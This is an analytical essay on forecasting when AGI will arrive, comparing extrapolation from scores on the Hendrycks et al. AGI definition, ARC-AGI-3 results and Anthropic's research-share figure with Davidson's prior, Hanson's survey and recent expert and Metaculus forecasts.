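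The earned-value rules transfer poorly to Hanson's question for other reasons. A contract lists the work to be done, and inspectors can check whether a piece is finished, but nobody has such a list for human-level AI. The rules also start at 15% or 20% complete, and apart from the two answers about constraint satisfaction, only one of Hanson's experts put progress that high. The Air Force study used only completed contracts, so it can't show how well early percentages predict the outcome of projects that fail.

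The usual error may even be in the opposite direction for AI than for contractors' projects. Contractors tend to underestimate the remaining work, so their projects run late and over budget. AI researchers may underestimate it too, but their field has received far more money and computation than anyone planned twenty years ago. For language, this appears to have more than offset any difficulty the experts overlooked.

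## Scoring AI systems against a definition of AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to list what an AI system must be able to do to count as AGI, so that progress could be reported as a percentage. They divided human intelligence into ten abilities, set tasks for each, and scored two of OpenAI's models. GPT-4, from March 2023, got 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, got 57%. A grader using this list makes dozens of small judgements, each of which other people can check, whereas Hanson's experts had to judge the distance to human ability in a whole field at once.

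### The ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. This is easier to achieve than AGI as Davidson defines it, because their list of abilities leaves out specialised professional knowledge that a well-educated adult may lack, such as how to design a bridge or diagnose a rare disease. Their definition also sets no limit on what the system costs to run.

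The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the list omits six physical or sensory abilities found in one version of the theory, including those involving smell, touch and movement. Each remaining ability is worth 10 points.

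| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
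| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Tell which of several shapes is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal or move a mouse pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

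Most points depend on a pass mark. To earn both points for science, a system needs the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the US Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take for college credit. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, it must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, without searching the internet. For pattern puzzles, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets and give the system one point for beating the average person and two for reaching the 90th percentile. They apply this scoring twice, once with the puzzles as pictures and once with the same puzzles in words.

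The memory-storage tests take longer. A grader might show the system 10 to 20 words, give it two days' worth of other experience, then open a new session and ask it to recall the words. Both models scored zero on this ability because they learn nothing lasting from use. A model can use a great deal of text within one session, which looks like memory, but it can't recall that text in the next session.

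Passing a named test is often necessary but not sufficient to earn a point, and graders can replace the tests with better ones. Scoring therefore still requires judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different totals, though two graders who disagree can find the task they disagree about.

### From two scores to a date

GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 in 29 months. Another 43 points at that pace would take

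29 × 43/30 = 42 months

from August 2025, which gives a full score in early 2029. This is Hanson's formula with GPT-4 as the starting point. GPT-5 had covered 30 of the 73 points that GPT-4 lacked, or 41% of the distance.

The projected date depends heavily on the starting point. A forecaster who treated the 57% as progress since 1956 would conclude that the first 57 points took 69 years and the other 43 will take 52, putting a full score in the late 2070s. The early date relies entirely on the pace of the latest 29 months. Errors in the score matter much less, since moving GPT-5's total by one point changes the date by only about two months.

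The breakdown by ability gives more reason for doubt. Of the 30 points gained, ten came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has the maximum score. Another ten came from adding vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether and which can be added only once. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 belong to memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, in which GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. If those three scores did not improve, the total could not exceed 77%, even with full marks in every other ability.

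In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) make a forecast by going through the missing abilities one at a time. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The straight line reaches 95% in about September 2028, so the two methods roughly agree. In a note added to a later posting of the essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the same figures. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no date, though they thought a full score was unlikely within a year of their paper.

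The essay sorts the remaining work into routine engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a change as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Khoja and Hiscott think only memory storage needs a breakthrough, and probably just a standard one. They have good evidence that some of the other work is routine engineering. Several models score 15 to 40 points higher on pattern puzzles presented in words than on the same puzzles presented as pictures, which suggests that their weakness is visual perception rather than reasoning. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA's questions, but Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often.

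Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. On a test that asks whether a video shows something physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and the pass mark is 85%. Khoja and Hiscott expect routine work to fix this because general improvements tend to raise scores on most tests. That may be true, but the same argument would apply to almost any missing ability.

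The 95% threshold also makes the forecast easier to fulfil than a forecast of AGI, because a system could score 96% without earning any of the four points for not inventing facts. The breakthrough is still necessary, since a system can't pass 95% without earning more than half the points for memory storage.

### If AGI needs every ability

Adding up points lets mathematics make up for memory. Fares Fourati objects to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), arguing that a system that fails completely at something essential isn't general, however high its average. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

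score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

where s is the percentage for each ability. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives weak abilities more influence, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table shows his scores, along with the dates they give by simple extrapolation. He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure used so far.

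| Way of combining the abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full score at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | Late 2028 |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | Early 2029 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% | 2038 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | No date |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | 2036 |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | No date |

The 2038 date means very little. A geometric mean is zero if any of its inputs is zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 16% if Fourati didn't replace zeros with a tiny positive number.

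His own measure also jumps too sharply to extrapolate. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. The ordinary average would rise by three points, but his measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would average 90% but score less than 40% on his measure. The lower score may well describe such a system more fairly, but the measure's sensitivity to a single weak ability makes past progress a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

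Fourati also argues that his scores agree better with other difficult tests. GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its designers made the questions.

His main objection is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues had largely conceded it in advance. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the straight line would reach a full score in early 2030, about a year later than with equal weights.

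If AGI needs every ability, it would arrive only when the slowest one reaches full marks. If each ability kept improving at its past pace, hearing would reach full marks in early 2027, vision in early 2029 and working memory in late 2032. The formula gives no date for the three abilities that gained nothing, because it would divide by zero.

AI systems can improve without scoring more points, because results below a pass mark earn none. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning with a pass mark of 80%, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and 70.8% for GPT-5 on part of the test. People average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of where things are and has a pass mark of 90%, the same two models got 38.8% and 59.7%. GPT-5 gets no points for either improvement. Extrapolating the raw results would be more informative than extrapolating the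 points.

Memory storage has no similar record of hidden progress. If it takes a single breakthrough, past scores can't be used to predict when that will come, and the question becomes more like Davidson's, which is how long researchers have tried and how often such efforts succeed. His table for forecasters who know how many parts remain doesn't help much here. GPT-5 falls short on eight of the ten abilities, and if each had an independent 20% chance of completion by 2036, as in that table, the chance of completing all eight would be about 1 in 400,000. Since two abilities reached full marks between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and five others improved, the assumption that the parts are independent and equally slow must be badly wrong.

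### Two other percentages

Scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 have risen much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best result was 0.5%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard software. At that pace, scores would reach 100% in less than four more months, around the end of 2026.

Even this short extrapolation is unreliable. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in late July, so the best score rose about 30 points in four months and then another 32 in six weeks. With OpenAI's special software, Astra had already nearly reached the extrapolation's endpoint.

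François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said at the launch that a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, told OpenAI that Astra was "a meaningful step change", and Live Science reports that it used about half as many actions per level as people did. But a score of 62.7% does not mean that AI has covered 62.7% of the distance to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues connect ARC-AGI-3 with one item on their list, the ability to adapt when the rules change without warning, which is worth one point out of 100. On their scale, the rise from 0.5% to a full score might therefore add one point.

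Anthropic publishes a percentage that is closer to practical work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028.

One weakness of the measure is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they could share the blind spots of the models they rated. People also supervise the work that Claude leads, so even if the figure reached 100%, Claude might still need someone to notice when an experiment was going wrong. AI research is also only one of the many kinds of mental work in Davidson's definition. The rise is still useful evidence about whether AI will speed up AI research, which matters for anyone who assumes that research proceeds at a constant pace.

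### What a score needs before anyone extrapolates it

Both readings have to measure the distance to the same endpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to use the best tests available at the time so that the definition doesn't go out of date. But if a grader in 2028 uses harder tests than the ones GPT-5 took, the change in the score will partly reflect the change in tests. Grading GPT-5 again with the new tests would solve this. The problem is harder to solve for Anthropic's percentage, because the total amount of research can change. If Claude made some experiments so cheap that the company ran ten times as many, Claude's share of the research would rise even if people did as much work as before.

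Each point on the scale also needs to represent roughly the same amount of work. On the AGI list, doing simple sums quickly and adapting to changing rules each earn one point, though nobody has shown that they take similar amounts of work. This would matter less if the missing points were about as hard as those already gained, but GPT-5's profile suggests that they are harder, since more than half are in abilities that hadn't improved since GPT-4. Scores for only two models can't show whether progress has been steady, because a straight line fits any two scores. Scoring the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be an easy way to find out.

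A score must also cover the abilities that AI systems still lack. ARC-AGI-3 fails this condition most clearly, because a system could solve every puzzle and still forget what its user told it yesterday. The AGI list covers much more, but its tasks are mostly short, and its memory tests span only days or a week. A system could score 100% without being tested on a six-month project. A forecaster who thinks such projects require abilities the list doesn't test should treat the predicted date of a 100% score as an early estimate for AGI, even if that prediction is reliable.

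Finally, developers must not be able to raise the score without improving the ability it measures. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on questions very similar to the tests, and recommend that graders reword questions or write new ones. Their pattern puzzles are private, but many of the other tests they name are public. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus (a co-author of the definition) argue that benchmark scores are often easy to game. They add that AGI has historically meant flexible competence in new situations, which success on a fixed set of tasks can't establish. They cite the 2025 definition in support because it demands dependable performance beyond the tests. But the definition's total score is still a sum of results on listed tasks, so their criticism applies to it whenever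 a grader relies mainly on the named tests.

Training AI systems for the test would make the extrapolated date too early. Training meant to improve real abilities can also distort the pace. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that hearing lags because large companies have given it low priority. If they are right, a company that decided to work on it might gain several points in a few months, but this would be little evidence of how soon anyone will solve memory.

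A straight line through the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores implies about 70% for a model released in September 2026. Graders could already check this by scoring a recent model, but there doesn't seem to be a published score for any model released in 2026. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The scores for individual abilities would matter as much as the total, since a model could reach 70% through better vision, hearing and working memory alone and still score zero for memory storage.

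## How forecasters have used and combined the estimates

Davidson wrote his report to inform the AI work of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds research and policy work on the risks of advanced AI. A funder mainly needs to know whether AGI might arrive soon enough to make such work urgent, and can judge this from a rough probability even when the date is very uncertain. Hanson estimated much later dates and used them to argue that it was too early to spend money on the problem.

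### Karnofsky and the burden of proof

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *AI Timelines*, a summary comparing Davidson's estimate with others that informed the foundation's grants. He was forecasting transformative AI, which he defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. One of the other forecasts was Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers could afford the computation such a system would need.

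| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

Karnofsky listed the survey and Cotra's model as probability estimates, but he put Davidson's prior under the heading "burden of proof". A sceptic could reasonably demand overwhelming evidence before believing that transformative AI will arrive within 15 years if the starting probability were one in a million, but much weaker evidence is enough if it is 8%, or even Davidson's low estimate of 1%. Karnofsky concluded that AI has a short history and fast-growing investment, so people should not be too surprised if transformative AI arrives soon.

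His final probabilities are much closer to the survey and Cotra's model than to the prior. If he had reached his two-thirds probability for 2100 by averaging the prior with Cotra's model, the prior's weight would have been about 22%, but he doesn't describe any such calculation.

Cotra later moved her own median to 2040. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and become more confident that training larger systems would be enough. Neither change would affect Davidson's estimate much, because it is insensitive to small changes in the definition and excludes evidence about how well larger systems work.

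### The weights Epoch AI's staff chose

Epoch AI's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, January 2023) compared five models and five forecasts based on judgement. Eight staff members each divided a total weight of 1 between the models, according to how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate.

| Model | Average weight | Range of weights | Chance by 2050 | Median |
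|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's prior | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Past changes in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Count of past insights | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% | 2064 |
| **Weighted average** | | | 27% | 2089 |

Hanson's survey is not in the table, though the model of economic growth builds on his other work. The method most similar to his is the count of insights, which Epoch AI connects with a research organisation called the Median Group. The modeller starts with a probability distribution over the fraction of the necessary discoveries that researchers have already made, then fits a straight line to the major discoveries since 1945 to estimate how fast they will make the rest. This replaces an expert's impression of past progress with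 a list that other people can check, but the total number of discoveries needed is still a guess. Two of the eight staff members gave this model no weight.

Davidson's prior has the second-highest weight, but its main effect is to lower the average. The weighted average of the five probabilities for 2050 is 29%, close to the 27% that Epoch AI obtained from fitted curves. Cotra's model contributes about 23 of the 29 percentage points and the prior contributes 3. If the prior were removed and the other weights kept in proportion, the average would be 36%.

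Epoch AI used a weighted average because it treated the models as rival sets of assumptions, each with some chance of being right. This approach doesn't suit Davidson's prior well, because the prior is an estimate for someone who has not yet looked at AI systems. Averaging it with Cotra's model is a little like averaging a doctor's diagnosis with the frequency of the disease in the whole population. Still, giving the prior some weight could guard against being misled by the details of current AI. Epoch AI warns readers not to take the weights too literally, and says that the combined result depends even more on the method of aggregation than on the weights.

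The judgement-based forecasts had a combined median of 2045. The staff gave the most weight to Samotsvety, a team with strong records in forecasting contests. Samotsvety recently shortened its forecasts, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to members moving away from outside-view models, the category that includes Davidson's.

### Did funders rely too much on the prior?

Some people concerned with AI safety have complained that funders gave Davidson's prior far too much weight. They argue that the method should apply as much to the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a person in conversation, as to AGI, because both were long-standing goals of the field. They say the method failed to predict that AI systems would reach the level of the Turing test, so funders should discard it.

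With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start date of 1956, Davidson's formula gives an 18% chance of success by the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. With 1/100, the chance is 40%. Events with those probabilities happen often, so one such success is only weak evidence against the method. The complaint is much stronger against anyone who used the prior as a final forecast, because that person would have ignored what ChatGPT showed about AI.

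A broader dispute about Open Philanthropy's beliefs began in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), an AI safety researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. He claimed that the foundation had adopted badly mistaken timelines and let them control its funding. His main example was Cotra's median of about 30 years, not Davidson's prior, and he asked insiders for evidence that he was wrong.

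In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher whose former research centre had received money from Open Philanthropy agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly described the foundation's view around 2020. He recalled that Davidson's estimate was significantly longer. But he thought these beliefs had little effect on grants for technical research, because people prefer to prepare for early AGI, where they can make more difference. Another commenter believed that most of the foundation's AI safety funding was aimed at AGI arriving in less than 30 years.

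A third reply is evidently Karnofsky's, since it describes his years overseeing the foundation's work on AI risk. He writes that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed "plenty to motivate urgent action", and that he spent a lot of time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He now gives more than a 50% chance by about 2031, and accepts that his earlier timelines may count as bad. He also argues that people can make good decisions with mediocre predictions, much as a trader can decide whether to buy a stock without estimating the probability of every future price.

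Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of defence. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week, and so makes the people shouting about lifeboats look foolish. Good grants would not answer this objection, because it concerns the foundation's public influence.

The replies make it unlikely that Davidson's prior determined where the money went, although they are recollections by people with reputations at stake. Shorter forecasts were also common in the same circles. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* reported that, in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight staff members gave median dates for AGI between 2024 and 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034.

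Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that a greater than 10% chance of AGI before 2036 was important to how highly he ranked the cause. This may be why Davidson also focused on 2036, a year he says he chose for "historical reasons." His central estimate of 8% was just below Karnofsky's threshold, and his high estimate of 18% was well above it. The prior could therefore show that the threshold was not absurd, but other evidence was needed to establish that the probability exceeded it.

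### What Hanson concluded from his estimate

In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He thought it wasn't useful to build up a field of AI safety that far ahead, because people would understand the problem better later and money spent now would not be available for other things. He also expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late, and believed that useful work on such problems usually starts from concrete designs.

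The last point is now a weaker reason to wait. Safety researchers in 2026 can study AI systems that millions of people use, even if AGI needs a different design. Hanson could reply that studying today's systems is reasonable but preparing for AGI is still premature, though that argument would depend entirely on his forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Hanson's more recent forecast of about 2150 is earlier than most of the dates implied by his survey. He doesn't seem to have revised it in 2025 or 2026. In explaining the forecast, he recalls reading about dramatic AI demonstrations in 1983, concluding that machines would soon outthink people, and leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go.

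This is a good argument against overreacting to a new model, but it also applies to his own survey, in which experts judged the same kind of distance. He could answer that experts judge past progress better than they judge what remains, but they have to judge both to estimate a percentage.

Other writers have used his view to mark the far end of the range. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes it. Its author defended this as a way to show readers the range of existing predictions, and planned to add that not all evidence is equal. Without that caution, readers may take the middle of a list of dates as the best estimate, regardless of how the list's author chose the two ends.

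### Choosing between the methods

Davidson advises extrapolating progress when people can reliably measure the fraction completed and its pace, and forecasting the precursors when a goal would have clear ones. A forecaster can check the first condition by asking two people to estimate the fraction separately. If they say that a field covered 40% and 60% of the distance in the last ten years, the remaining waits at a constant pace are 15 and about 7 years, so both people expect success within two decades. If they say 5% and 20% over 20 years, the waits are 380 and 80 years, and the method narrows the forecast very little.

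Forecasters also need to check the estimated pace of progress, and the two published scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI definition are too few for that. So for AGI as a whole, the estimated fraction of progress is too uncertain to replace the prior. Forecasters can use such a fraction for a narrow task with a stable test, such as transcribing speech, as long as they don't treat success at that task as AGI.

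The condition about precursors is harder to apply. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a description of AI's effect on programming as a "magnitude-9 earthquake". If AI that can do most programming is a precursor of AGI, it no longer makes sense to forecast only from the years since 1956, and it is more useful to ask how long AGI takes to follow. But nobody has a record of how long that gap usually lasts, and people disagree about whether programming is a late step towards AGI or just a task that suits current systems. The prior is still useful as the starting point for an estimate that also uses this evidence.

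### Starting from the prior and adding evidence of progress

Given what the isolated person knows, the calendar-year prior gives a 2.6% chance that AGI will arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036.

The forecaster now looks at what AI systems can do. Suppose systems as capable as those of 2026 would exist by now in half of the 26 histories with early AGI, but in 5% of the 974 without it. Keeping only the histories with such systems leaves 13 with early AGI and about 49 without, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13/62, or 21%.

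The evidence in this example is ten times likelier if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. The general calculation is

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the chance that AGI arrives by 2036 divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 2.6% gives odds of 0.026/0.974, or 0.0267. Multiplying by ten gives 0.267, and dividing 0.267 by 1.267 turns the odds back into a probability of 21%.

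| Starting probability | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 50% |
| 2.6% | 7% | 21% | 44% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% | 84% |

The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and choosing the real one is the hardest part. The forecaster has to judge how often systems like today's would appear in histories where AGI is still decades or centuries away. Hanson's argument about demonstrations implies that such systems would appear often, which makes the ratio small. Someone who agrees with him on every test score could still choose a larger ratio if they think that AI able to do real programming work is a very different kind of evidence from a demonstration.

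Forecasters should use an expert's estimate of fractional progress in the same step. If an expert judges that language technology has covered 80% of the distance, the forecaster should ask how much more likely that estimate is if AGI is near than if it is far off. The estimate is weaker evidence if experts give similar ones in every period of excitement than if they have rarely done so before.

Forecasters who combine the estimates should avoid counting evidence twice. The 2.6% already accounts for the failure to build AGI since 1956, so that failure can't also be a reason to lower the ratio. Davidson's computation-based estimate already includes the growth in computing power, so a forecaster who starts from it can't count that growth again as a sign of progress.

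Test results overlap as well. If three results are independent and each is three times as likely if AGI is near than if it isn't, their combined likelihood ratio is 27, which raises a probability of 2.6% to 42%. If all three tests measure the same ability, the combined ratio may be little more than 3, and the probability rises to only about 7%. Forecasts overlap too. Karnofsky's 2021 estimate relied partly on Cotra's model, so agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between two independent forecasts would be. Some readers of Epoch AI's review gave outside-view models more weight because they suspected an echo chamber among forecasters.

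Averaging the dates from the two methods gives a year that neither supports. The calendar-year prior now has a median of 2395, and a straight line through the two scores on the AGI definition reaches 100% in early 2029, so the average is 2212. If AGI arrived that year, the straight line would be wrong by nearly two centuries, and the prior gives about a two-thirds chance that AGI arrives after 2212. Averaging also leaves out the chance of AGI in the next ten years, which funders most need to know.

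Expert forecasts have the same problem. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts a January 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the view of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The midpoint between their dates is about 2036, but it would be a mistake to plan as if AGI were likely to arrive around then and unlikely at other times.

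### How current forecasts compare

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers its panel gave in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Davidson's definition is stricter, because it covers virtually every cognitive task, requires the system to do each as well as any human, and allows no extra cost.

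The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

With the 80% included, the experts' chance of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate answers. Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not, because that date leaves out the 80%.

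In October 2022, users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a median date of 2039 for the first general AI system, according to Epoch AI. By late July 2026, the median was October 2032. The question requires a single system that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. Davidson's definition doesn't require assembling the car, but it covers much more mental work.

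The likelihood ratio is a rough way to compare these forecasts with the prior. The calendar-year prior gives a 3.4% chance of AGI by 2039. Raising that to the experts' 20% requires evidence that is about seven times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. For the end of 2032, raising the prior's 1.6% to the 50% on Metaculus requires a ratio of about 60. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, but the Metaculus forecasters are also treating recent progress as far stronger evidence than the experts are.

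The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on evidence that Davidson excludes and that Hanson's formula does not include. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. These figures imply that the speed-up above 1 doubled about every two months. After correcting for an unusually capable model, the update lengthens this doubling time to 3.5 months, and it more cautiously estimates the present doubling time at five months.

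Like Hanson's method, this depends on people's impressions of progress. According to the update, employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but a constant bias would not explain the rise. That is true, though the bias could have grown as employees became more enthusiastic. The project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. One of its forecasters had a median for AGI of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025, where AGI meant AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all mental work.

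There is some evidence that the forecasters who expect slower progress are underestimating it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI systems can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

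Superforecasters had made a larger error about spending. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, they predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million. The mistakes about spending and software tests are a reason to give less weight to the panel's later dates for AGI, but they don't prove that the same people are wrong about AGI, which might still need something that neither spending nor the tests measure.

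Forecasts based on current systems can also change direction quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* examined why many forecasters switched to later dates that year, including evidence that further training by trial and error was inefficient. By August 2026, the organisation was explaining a shift towards earlier dates. Over the same period, Davidson's calendar-year estimate of the probability of AGI in the next year barely changed from 1 in 370.
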